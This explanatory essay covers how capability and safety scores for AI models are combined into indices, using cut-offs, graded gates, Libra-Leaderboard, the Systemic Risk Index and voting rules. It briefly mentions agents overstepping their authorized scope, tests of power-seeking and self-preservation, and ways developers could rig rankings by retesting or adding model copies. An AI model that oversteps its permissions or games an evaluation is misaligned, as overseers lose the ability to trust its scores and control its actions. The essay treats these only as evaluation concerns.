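With a cut-off of 0.60, A's scope score can rise from 0.20 to 0.59 without changing the ranking. A further 0.01 moves A from exclusion to first place, because its capability score is 0.90. The earlier rise roughly halves the number of tasks in which A oversteps its permissions, so a developer who watched only the gated ranking would miss most of the progress.

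The jump at the cut-off matters more because evaluators can only estimate the scores. Suppose a model must give a safe response in at least 95 of 100 trials. A model whose true rate of safe responses is 96% meets the standard, but by chance it will give six or more unsafe responses, and so fail, about 21% of the time. A model whose true rate is 94% will pass about 44% of the time, even though it falls below the standard.

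Each added cut-off gives a model another chance to fail. Suppose each test has 100 items and a cut-off of 95% safe responses. A model whose true rate is 96% on each of five independent tests will pass all five only about 30% of the time. Retesting has the opposite effect. If a developer can run one test three times and report the best result, a model whose true rate is 94% will pass more than 80% of the time.

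MCC has had this problem with real countries. In 2017, CGD pointed out that countries from the 32nd to the 77th percentile on Control of Corruption had overlapping margins of error. About half of all candidates were statistically indistinguishable from the median, yet half of that group passed and half failed.

Benin was developing a grant programme with MCC when its score slipped from just above the median to just below it, and MCC didn't reselect it for fiscal year 2014. MCC found no clear policy change that explained the decline. Benin passed the next year and signed its agreement in September 2015. Sierra Leone, which had also narrowly failed, got a much smaller programme, as did Kosovo a few years later.

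CGD had argued at the time that MCC should drop the compulsory corruption indicator altogether. In its more moderate 2017 article, CGD accepts a strict cut-off when MCC first selects a country, because the rule is at least transparent, even if luck decides many cases. But once a country has started work on a programme, CGD thinks MCC should end it only because of a real decline in policy. This distinction seems right, because a mistake does more harm at that stage.

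### Reducing the errors

Running more trials reduces both kinds of error. With 1,000 trials and the same 95% cut-off, the model that is truly 96% safe fails about 5% of the time instead of 21%, and the 94% model passes about 10% of the time instead of 44%.

Another solution is to require the lower end of a confidence interval for the true rate, and not just the observed rate, to be at least the 95% cut-off. The next table uses a one-sided 95% confidence bound, so a model whose true rate is exactly at the cut-off has at most a 5% chance of passing.

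| Trials | What must be at least 95% | Unsafe responses allowed | A 94% safe model passes | A 96% safe model passes | A 99% safe model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Observed rate | 5 | 44% | 79% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | Observed rate | 50 | 10% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 100 | Lower bound | 1 | 2% | 9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | Lower bound | 38 | Under 1% | 41% | Over 99% |

With only 100 trials, the lower bound keeps out nearly all models that are slightly too unsafe, but it also fails a 96% model nine times out of ten. That model would need about 5,000 trials to pass about 96% of the time. Whether the extra trials are worth the money depends on how harmful it is to pass an unsafe model compared with failing a safe one. If an unsafe release could do serious damage, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the developer. If the gate only decides which models appear in a ranking, the observed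 rate from a larger sample is probably good enough.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If an evaluator writes 20 prompts and rewords each five times, the 100 results contain less information than results from 100 different prompts would. Running more trials also doesn't help if the prompts are unlike the situations in which the model will be used.

CGD proposed that MCC let a selected country keep its pass as long as its score stayed within the margin of error of its score in the year of selection. An AI evaluator could apply the same rule to updated versions of a model that has already passed. Because each update would be compared with the original score, the model would lose this protection once small declines added up to more than the margin of error. Under CGD's proposal, the board could still drop a country for other reasons, and an evaluator should keep that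 option too.

### Graded gates

A builder can also replace the jump with a slope. Take the lower of a model's two safety scores and give no credit for capability at 0.50 or below, full credit at 0.80 or above, and a proportional share in between:

share of credit = (lower safety score − 0.50) / 0.30

The index is the capability score times this share.

| | Lower safety score | Capability | Index with a cut-off of 0.60 | Index with the graded gate |
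|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.65 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.325 |
| Model C | 0.85 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

B now gets half of its capability score and falls behind C. If a measurement error lowered B's safety score by 0.01, B's index would fall by about 0.02. With a strict cut-off at 0.65, the same error would reduce B's index to zero.

The slope brings back some compensation for safety scores between 0.50 and 0.80, because a more capable model can offset a smaller share of credit. But the gate limits this. A model with B's safety score and perfect capability would get 0.50, still less than C's 0.525. Below a safety score of 0.50, no amount of capability helps, and the index still doesn't show A's progress there, so the builder should publish the safety scores next to the index.

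Wang (2025), in *Robust Metric Aggregation for Foundation Models*, proposes a different way to combine scores for developers who compare versions of a model during training. It takes a harmonic or geometric mean of the sub-scores, applies a penalty for every sub-score that has fallen since an earlier version, and raises a separate flag when one falls below a set minimum. The flag is useful because a developer can follow gradual progress in the index and still see that a model has missed a minimum.

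Although a graded index can't make a yes-or-no decision less abrupt, it can inform the many decisions that have more than two possible outcomes. If an agent has a scope score of 0.65, for example, a company might not trust it to delete files but could still let it read copies of them. The company could then extend the agent's permissions if later tests go better.

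## Capability and safety in one number

Whether a capability should raise or lower an AI model's score depends on what the index measures. Skill at coding should raise the score if the index measures how useful models are, but lower it if the index measures how much harm they could do, because a model that can find security flaws in a company's software can help people fix them or exploit them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which one might judge worse than GPT-2 because it is capable enough to help with designing weapons. The Human Development Index doesn't have this problem, since a longer life, more schooling and a higher income all raise a country's score, whatever the reader wants to use the index for.

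### When more capability makes a model worse

The sign of capability can also depend on how the model behaves. Suppose an agent with capability c does c units of good on each task in which it stays within its authorized scope, and h times as much harm on each task in which it oversteps. If it stays within scope in a share s of its tasks, then

average value per task = c × (s − h × (1 − s))

The part in brackets is positive only if the scope score s is above h / (1 + h). Below that threshold, a more capable agent does more net harm. The threshold is 0.50 if overstepping does as much harm as a clean task does good, 0.75 if it does three times as much harm, and 0.99 if it does 99 times as much.

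With h = 3, extra capability makes model C from the invented example more valuable, because C's scope score is 0.85. It makes A (0.20) and B (0.65) more harmful. This supports using a gate and suggests where to put the cut-off. But an ordinary gate just gives a model below the cut-off no credit for capability, when here capability should count against it. The calculation is crude, since it assumes that benefit and harm grow with capability at the same rate, and h is usually a guess.

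Two published indices fix the sign of capability in advance, in opposite directions.

### Libra-Leaderboard

*Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) counts capability as a benefit and is designed to reward models that are both capable and safe. Its first ranking, from December 2024, covered 26 models. The safety scores came from 57 datasets, which included openly harmful requests, disguised attacks, and harmless prompts that an oversensitive model might refuse.

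If x is a model's capability and y its safety, both from 0 to 1, the combined score is

1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

The formula calculates how far each score falls short of 1, takes the root mean square of the two shortfalls, and subtracts the result from 1. The combined score therefore depends on how far the model is from the ideal point, where both scores are 1. Li and colleagues chose this rule over a plain average and the root mean square of the scores themselves.

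| Capability | Safety | Average | Root mean square | Distance from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

The average gives the first two models the same score. The root mean square raises the scores of lopsided models so much that a capable model with zero safety ranks above one with 0.7 on both. Only the distance rule ranks the balanced model higher.

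The rule still doesn't act as a gate, because a perfectly capable model with a safety score of zero gets 0.29 and ranks above a model with 0.25 on both. The rule is also symmetric, so a perfectly safe model with a capability score of zero also gets 0.29.

Under this rule, one point of safety is worth (1 − y) / (1 − x) points of capability. For a model that scores 0.9 on capability and 0.4 on safety, that is six points, compared with 2.25 under a geometric mean. For a model that scores 0.5 on capability and zero on safety, it is two points, whereas under a geometric mean no gain in capability would help. The distance rule is strict with models that are nearly perfect on one score and fairly lenient with models that are close to zero on one. It doesn't need a floor value for zeros, but it lets capability make up for very low safety, which is where a builder worried about safety would least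 want compensation.

Li and colleagues planned to change the test items every quarter so that developers couldn't train on them. *Highlighting LLM safety* (2025) reported the leaderboard's launch in February 2025. It was published by MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that supported the start-up behind the leaderboard. The first ranking, which included models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, is now only of historical interest, but its formula is still usable.

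### The Systemic Risk Index

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, count capability as a hazard. Their Systemic Risk Index, which the organization EuroSafeAI hosts, gives safer models higher scores, despite its name. The formula is a weighted geometric mean:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the model's safety score and c is its capability score, both out of 100, and readers set the weight w with a slider. Capability has no effect when w = 0, but it alone determines the ranking when w = 1, so the least capable model comes first regardless of its safety score. With s = 80 and w = 0.5, a model with a capability score of 60 gets 57, while a model with a capability score of 20 gets 80.

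Suppose model B's reasoning and coding scores both rose from 0.65 to 0.90, while its scores on both safety tests stayed at 0.65. Libra-Leaderboard's formula would raise its overall score from 0.65 to 0.74. The Systemic Risk Index with w = 0.5 would lower its score from 48 to 25. Both results are defensible, because a buyer could reasonably rate the improved model higher and a regulator could reasonably rate it lower.

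The geometric mean is a questionable way to express risk, though. To cause harm, a model usually needs both the ability and some readiness to do so, much as a state in Goertz's example needs both opportunity and willingness to act abroad. If both are necessary, a very low value of either should make a model safe, but this formula gives a high score only to models that do well on both safety and incapability. With w = 0.5, a model with perfect safety and a capability of 60 gets 63, the same as a model with a safety score of 50 and a capability of 20. Multiplying capability by the shortfall in safety would instead give the first model a risk of zero and the second a positive risk.

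Some penalty is reasonable, because a perfect score on a limited set of tests doesn't prove that a model is always safe, and a capable model can do more damage when the tests have missed something. But the penalty should shrink as the tests improve, which a fixed w doesn't allow.

### What goes into the safety score

The safety score covers the four risks that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Emmerson and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks.

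The published company scores match the result of averaging the tests within each risk and then averaging the four risks, which gives individual tests very uneven weights. Loss of control has only one graded test, a set of forced-choice questions about tendencies such as power-seeking and self-preservation, so that test makes up a quarter of the safety score. Each of the eleven graded tests for harmful manipulation makes up 1/44.

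Averaging also lets a high score on one benchmark fully offset a low score on another again. Google's models score 97.2 on HarmBench's weapons requests but only 24.6 on SOSBench, whose requests are for more specific, operationally useful help. The average is 60.9, which earns a B- for weapons risk.

Emmerson and colleagues show three further tests on the dashboard but leave them out of the grades. One is WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which correct answers count against the model. Anthropic's models score 8.1 on it, and including it with equal weight would cut their weapons score from 85.7 to 59.8 and penalize knowledge that the capability term already penalizes. Another tests whether a model refuses legitimate security questions. Without it, a model that refused every request would look perfectly safe on the weapons and cyber tests. That may be acceptable in a risk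 index, but a buyer would need to know about the refusals.

### Worst-case scoring

Models may have seen public benchmarks in training, so Emmerson and colleagues grade the original items only for comparison. For the score, they reword each request, switch it between formal and casual language, reframe it, and ask the model to reconsider its response. They also place the request in a longer scenario in which the model is an assistant with a job and documents. The average score gives the reworded requests and the scenarios equal weight. The worst-case score averages a model's lowest result on each item.

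Scores fell by 14.76 to 36.59 points when they switched from the average to the worst case.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.85 | 73.09 | 14.76 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 | 22.07 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.31 | 49.28 | 23.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.42 | 35.83 | 36.59 |

Gemma, Qwen and Llama are nearly tied on average, but Llama is more than 13 points behind the other two in the worst case. The worst case matters for misuse, because someone who wants harmful help can keep rephrasing a request until the model complies. The average is often more relevant for accidents, because it better reflects how often things go wrong.

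Some of the fall is inevitable. If a model responds safely 90% of the time, independently on each of five versions of an item, it responds safely to all five only 59% of the time. Its score would fall by 31 points even if no version were harder than the others. If Claude Sonnet 5's failures were independent in this way, its score would have fallen by about 35 points. It fell by 15, which suggests that its failures cluster on the same items.

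The lowest result can also come from a faulty rewrite. A human rater compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and judged that 83% tested the same harm. But for harmful manipulation, the rater judged that only half of the sampled paraphrases and changes of register tested the same harm. The worst-case score for that risk may therefore partly reflect requests that test something else.

Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard and rate 13 statements about it. Twenty agreed that they understood what the score represents, but only ten that they understood what it doesn't represent. Sixteen agreed that they understood how the capability weight affects the ranking, and twelve that the dashboard makes clear that one score isn't enough to call an organization safe. The volunteers were a small convenience sample, and their ratings show only how well they thought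 they understood the index, but the gap between the first two figures should concern anyone who publishes a single number.

### When the capability scale changes

Emmerson and colleagues take the capability score c from version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. Suppose w = 0.5 and two models have invented safety scores of 82 and 80. Their capability scores are the ones Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 got on earlier versions and on version 4.3.

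| | Safety | Earlier capability score | Risk index | Capability score on version 4.3 | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 82 | 63 | 55.1 | 51 | 63.4 |
| Second model | 80 | 60 | 56.6 | 50 | 63.2 |

Both models appear to become much safer, and the first overtakes the second, although neither has changed. Judging by the published grades, both would rise from a C+ to a B-.

The formula also assumes that a capability score of 100 has a specific meaning. If someone rescaled capability so that the best current model scored 100, that model's risk index would be zero at any positive w, even with perfect safety. The Epoch Capabilities Index would need rescaling before it could be used in the formula, because GPT-5 scores 150 on it, which would make 100 − c negative.

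A builder can avoid spurious changes over time by keeping one version of the capability index and testing new models on it. But a general index is still only a rough proxy for dangerous abilities. A model's score on office work is weak evidence of whether it could help with a cyberattack, so a test of the relevant ability would be a better choice for c.

### Safety tests that track capability

Both indices assume that the safety score measures something other than capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested this assumption. It took the scores of 26 chat models on a set of capability benchmarks and extracted the single component that best explained the differences between models, which accounted for about 71% of the variance. It then calculated the correlation between each safety benchmark's ranking of the models and this component's ranking. In the table, a positive correlation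 means that more capable models look safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Responses that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
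| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress, which such benchmarks make easy.

The way a test is scored can determine how closely its results correlate with capability. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, while the calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20. The Brier score is in effect a composite index in which accuracy can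 make up for poor calibration.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a similar contrast for R-Judge, a test in which models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. R-Judge's headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16 with the same scores.

A safety test can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability, because more capable models may really be better at recognizing moral considerations. Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties will improve as models do, and advise researchers to concentrate on those that won't. But an index counts capability twice if its safety score comes mostly from tests that correlate with capability. Under Libra-Leaderboard's formula, a developer could then raise both x and y just by training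 a larger model.

Later tests broadly support the general finding. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other, and the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of refusal and over-refusal were exceptions. The findings held separately for models from before and after October 2024, so they aren't specific to one generation of models.

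One example is BBQ, a widely used bias test. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

Other results show much weaker links. *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how prone models are to unsafe behaviour, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general quality. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the negative relation between capability and avoiding misaligned behaviour shrank from −0.44 to −0.16 when the comparison grew from 21 models to 40, although the change was within the margin of error. The link therefore varies too much between tests for an index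 builder to assume it. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety test report its correlation with capability, and a builder can do the same for each sub-score.

### The case for two numbers

Publishing capability and safety as separate scores avoids having to decide whether capability should raise or lower an index. A buyer can treat capability as a benefit, while a regulator can treat it as a hazard. Both can also compare models of similar capability and prefer the safer one. These comparisons are informative because *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that models from different developers with similar knowledge scores often differed in safety.

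Two numbers, one for capability and one for safety, may still be too few. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to describe eight safety benchmarks, so a single safety score hides trade-offs within safety. Someone who has to approve or reject a model also still needs a rule for using the two numbers together.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes such a rule for the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study as outside advice that doesn't represent the Commission's position. Vanschoren argues that high capability isn't the same as high risk, and that a model below the frontier can still have dangerous tendencies. He therefore recommends two triggers for classifying a model as a systemic risk, one based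 on capability benchmarks and one on safety benchmarks.

Because thorough safety testing is expensive, he would test models in two stages. Every model would first take fairly cheap capability tests and quick checks for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Models above a capability threshold, and models intended for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, would go on to detailed safety tests for particular risks. Most other models would skip the detailed tests unless the quick checks raised a concern.

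Capability serves as a threshold here too, but models that pass it get more scrutiny instead of more credit. This seems better than subtracting the capability score from 100, because a strong model that does well on the safety tests loses no points for being capable. The threshold also only has to separate models that need detailed testing from those that don't, so small errors in the capability score matter less for models far from the threshold.

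However, the first stage could miss a model that has modest general capability but is unusually likely to help with cyberattacks or weapons, which is the kind of model Vanschoren wants safety benchmarks to detect. Neither of the quick checks covers those two risks, so such a model could avoid detailed testing if its developer presented it as an ordinary assistant. Adding a short set of cyber and weapons requests to the first stage would close most of this gap with little extra work.

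## Combining rankings instead of scores

The averages and gates so far all use the models' scores. A builder can instead keep only the order of the models on each test, treat the tests as voters and the models as candidates, and combine the rankings with a voting rule. In the invented example, the four tests rank the models like this:

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A (0.90) | B (0.65) | C (0.50) |
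| Coding | A (0.90) | B (0.65) | C (0.55) |
| Refusing misuse | C (0.85) | A (0.80) | B (0.65) |
| Staying within authorized scope | C (0.85) | B (0.65) | A (0.20) |

The main reason to combine rankings instead of scores, given in *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022), is that rankings don't need a common scale. To add a model's accuracy to its speed, a builder has to decide how many seconds a point of accuracy is worth. Ranking models by accuracy and by speed doesn't require that decision. Rankings also stay the same whether the builder uses percentages, z-scores or log-odds. The drawback is that a ranking doesn't show how far apart the models are.

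### Three voting rules

The Borda count gives a model one point for every model it beats on each test. With three models, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. A gets 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 5 points, C gets 4 and B gets 3.

A therefore wins. It ranks last on scope and would get the same points there whether it scored 0.20 or 0.64, because B has 0.65. But if A scored 0.86 on refusing misuse instead of 0.80, it would overtake C on that test and lead by 6 points to 3, even though its plain average would rise by only 0.015.

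The mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats on a test, averaged over the tests. If there are no ties, it is the Borda count divided by a constant:

mean win rate = Borda points / (number of tests × (number of models − 1))

A's mean win rate is 5 / (4 × 2) = 0.625, C's is 0.50 and B's is 0.375. The two rules always give the same order because the divisor is the same for every model.

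Pairwise majority compares two models at a time and ranks the one that wins more tests higher. A beats B by three tests to one, but A ties with C and C ties with B, so the comparisons don't produce a consistent ranking. If the builder merges reasoning and coding into one capability test, C beats both A and B by two to one, which shows that counting capability twice distorts votes as well as averages.

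### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule is free of serious faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* sets out his conditions, which in terms of tests and models are:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every test ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- No single test always decides the overall ranking.
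- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two (the independence of irrelevant alternatives).

With at least two tests and three models, no rule that always produces a consistent overall ranking can meet all four conditions. Pairwise majority meets them but doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. The Borda count always produces one but violates the last condition.

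To see how, suppose C's developer also enters a copy of C that is slightly worse on every test.

| | Borda points before | Borda points with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 7 |
| Model B | 3 | 5 |
| Model C | 4 | 8 |
| Copy of C | | 4 |

Adding the copy moves C above A, although the original three models haven't changed. C gains four points because it beats the copy on every test, while A gains only two points because the copy beats it on both safety tests. Min-max scores similarly depend on which models are included.

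Maskin (2024) argues in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* that the independence condition is unjustifiably strong and that the impossibility disappears under a suitably modified version. Relaxing the condition makes some sense, because if twenty models fall between two others on a test, the gap between those two is probably large, and the Borda count uses this information. But a developer who can add models to the pool can manipulate the Borda count.

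Averages of scores escape Arrow's theorem because they use more than the rankings, but they need a common scale.

### Cycles and reversals in real data

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for both faults in MMLU results from Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. The voters in this study are different measurements on the same subject, such as accuracy, response time and output length, rather than different tests.

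Three models' results on formal logic show how majority voting can go round in a circle:

| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter outputs are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model therefore loses to another on two of the three measures.

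Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Cycles are less common than that figure suggests, because a subject counts if any three of six measurements produce a cycle among any three models. When they used only accuracy, time and length, and tested 83 sets of models on every subject, they got a consistent majority ranking in 81% of cases.

For the second fault, they took the 15 most accurate models on each subject and ranked them by their average place on accuracy, time and length, which is equivalent to a Borda count. They then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, the added model reversed the order of at least two of the others. In world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so only Claude lost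 a place in the ranking by time.

Rofin and colleagues saw the same tendency on GLUE, an older set of language tests. They added 30 systems to a leaderboard one at a time, in random order. New systems changed the order of those already listed about eight times per run under the Borda count, about three times under a rule based on pairwise majorities, and never under a plain average.

### When majority voting works

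Gordienko and colleagues point out that Arrow's first condition is too demanding for benchmarks, because measurements of models are related to each other and don't produce every possible combination of rankings. They tested three patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking:

- **Single-peaked:** We can line up the models so that each measurement has a favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. With three models, this means that at least one of them never comes last.
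- **Group-separable:** We can split any set of three or more models into two groups so that every measurement puts one whole group above the other. The measurements may disagree about which group is better.
- **Distance-restricted:** Any two measurements disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

The first two guarantees also require an odd number of voters. The invented example is group-separable, because on every test C ranks either above both A and B or below both. But it has four tests, and two of its three comparisons are ties.

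How often the patterns occurred depended on what the measurements had in common. The next table covers sets of three measurements, using the 83 sets of models on all 57 subjects.

| Measurements | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82% | 88% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 40% | 54% | 81% |

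Across all the sets of three to six measurements, 69% of cases were single-peaked, 77% were group-separable and 28% were distance-restricted. Random rankings would give 35%, 37% and 5%.

The first row is weaker evidence for majority voting than it looks, because its accuracy measurements are only slightly different ways of marking the same answers. In the second row, two nearly identical accuracy measurements can usually outvote the efficiency measurement, so the ranking is consistent mostly because accuracy decides it. An index of capability and safety is probably more like the last row, since its sub-scores measure different things. Majority voting usually produced a consistent ranking there too, although most of the model sets had only three to five models. With nine models and three measurements, 80% of rankings were consistent.

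If the majority ranking isn't consistent, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model still beats all the others. If none does, they would shortlist the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. This is sensible advice for a buyer, who needs a good model but not a complete ranking.

The study's models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models might give different percentages. But the voting rules themselves make cycles and reversals possible, however good the models are.

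### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found that rankings are less stable when the tests disagree more. For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, they ranked the top 20% of models among themselves, then searched the other 80% for models that would change this order the most if added. On more than half of the benchmarks, some model could move by at least half the length of the list. However, seven of the eleven covered only 26 models, so their top groups had about five models and a move of half the list was only two places.

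Averages had a similar weakness. Zhang and Hardt simulated replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models without changing their order. This has the same effect as lowering the test's weight. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tests range from common sense to mathematics, the most disruptive choice of noise reversed the order of 54% of model pairs. On GLUE, whose tests are more alike, it reversed 11%. These are extreme cases, because the noise could replace nearly all of a test's answers. With at least half of each test intact, the figure for the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%.

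The correlation between disagreement and instability was 0.96 for averages and 0.61 for win rates, though these figures are based on few benchmarks. An index that includes tests of both refusal and over-refusal will probably be somewhat unstable whichever rule it uses, because the two correlate negatively. Dropping one type of test would make the ranking more stable but hide the trade-off between them.

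### How hard it is to rig the result

Voting rules may have an advantage when developers train on the tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tests a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. It assumes that training on a test gives a perfect score on it and changes nothing else. The table shows the median number of tests across all models.

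| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The arithmetic mean is easier to rig than the mean win rate because a few perfect scores can raise a model's average a lot. Under the mean win rate, a perfect score counts only as a first place, which adds little for the leading models because they already rank near the top on most tests.

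But the study keeps the pool of models fixed. As the copy of C showed, a developer may be able to gain places under the mean win rate by entering another model, without training on anything. A leaderboard that uses this rule should therefore limit how many versions each developer can enter.

HELM originally used the mean win rate because its measurements had different scales. According to Gordienko and colleagues, Stanford CRFM's later *HELM Capabilities* leaderboard (2025) switched to the mean score because win rates depend on which models are in the pool and react strongly to small differences in scores.

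### Minimum conditions and vetoes

Rofin and colleagues offer eight voting rules for benchmarks. In the invented example, each rule either puts A in first place or produces no winner.

| Rule | How it chooses | First place |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | A and C tie |
| Borda | Most points for models beaten | A |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third | A |
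| Threshold | Fewest last places, with ties broken by places near the bottom | A |
| Baldwin | Repeated Borda counts, each dropping the lowest model | A and C tie |
| Condorcet | Beats every other model by majority | None |
| Copeland | Most majority wins minus losses | A |
| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat | A and C tie |

The Threshold rule counts how often each model ranks last and ignores their scores, so it doesn't set a minimum standard, despite its name. C ranks last on reasoning and coding, so the rule eliminates it first. A and B each rank last once, and A wins the tie-break.

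Weights don't solve the problem either. In a weighted majority vote, a test's weight is its number of votes, which is closer to the ordinary idea of importance than a rate of exchange is. With the earlier weights (1/7 each for reasoning and coding, 2/7 for refusing misuse and 3/7 for scope), C beats both others, but A still beats B by 4/7 to 3/7. B is ahead of A only on scope, so B can beat A only if scope has more than half the votes. Scope would then decide every comparison between two models unless they tied on it, and only then would the other tests matter.

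Arrow's theorem excludes a rule that always follows one evaluation's ranking, which it calls a dictatorship. That condition makes sense for people, who all have a claim to influence the result, but a coding test has no such claim. The index's builder may reasonably want scope to come first. The problem is that the index would then rank a model that scores 0.99 on scope above one that scores 0.98, however much better the second is at everything else.

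A veto lets one test reject a model without deciding the rest of the ranking. But a veto based on rank, such as rejecting whichever model comes last on scope, has the same fault as a cut-off at the median, because the number of models that pass doesn't depend on how safe they are. A useful veto has to compare each score with a fixed cut-off, which uses information that a ranking discards.

The builder should apply that cut-off before counting the votes. With a cut-off of 0.60 on scope, A drops out, and B and C tie with two Borda points each. If the builder counts the votes first and removes A afterwards, C beats B by 4 points to 3 only because the count included A, which failed the cut-off.

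## How far the result depends on the rule, and what each rule rewards

An index builder usually has several defensible ways to normalize the sub-scores, weight them and combine them. A reader who sees only the final ranking can't tell whether another choice would have changed it. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposed two calculations to check this. Uncertainty analysis recomputes the index under many combinations of choices and measures how much the ranks vary. Sensitivity analysis then measures how much of that variation comes from each choice.

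### A small sensitivity analysis

We can do this by hand for model A in the invented example, using two rules and two sets of weights. The table gives A's rank among the three models. Weights are listed in the order reasoning, coding, refusing misuse and staying within scope.

| | Equal weights | Weights of 1/7, 1/7, 2/7 and 3/7 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1st | 3rd |
| Geometric mean | 3rd | 3rd |

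A's average rank over the four cases is 2.5, and the variance is 0.75. To find how much of this comes from the rule alone, we average A's rank within each row, which gives 2 for the arithmetic mean and 3 for the geometric mean. The variance of those two averages is 0.25, a third of the total. In general,

share due to a choice = variance of the average result for each option / total variance

Averaging within each column shows that the weights also account for a third of the variance in A's rank. The last third comes from the interaction between the rule and the weights, because A comes first only if the builder picks both the arithmetic mean and equal weights. Changing either one puts A last.

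A second measure, the total effect, includes a choice's interactions with other choices. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the builder had settled every other choice. With equal weights, A's rank is 1 or 3 depending on the rule (a variance of 1), and with the other weights the rule doesn't change it (a variance of 0). The average is 0.5, which is two thirds of the total variance, so the rule's total effect is two thirds. The weights also have a total effect of two thirds. Total effects can add up to more than 1 because each interaction counts towards every choice involved in it.

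Normalization could be a third choice, but the builder has to leave out combinations that make no sense. For example, min-max scaling over these three models would give each a zero on at least one test, so all three geometric means would be zero.

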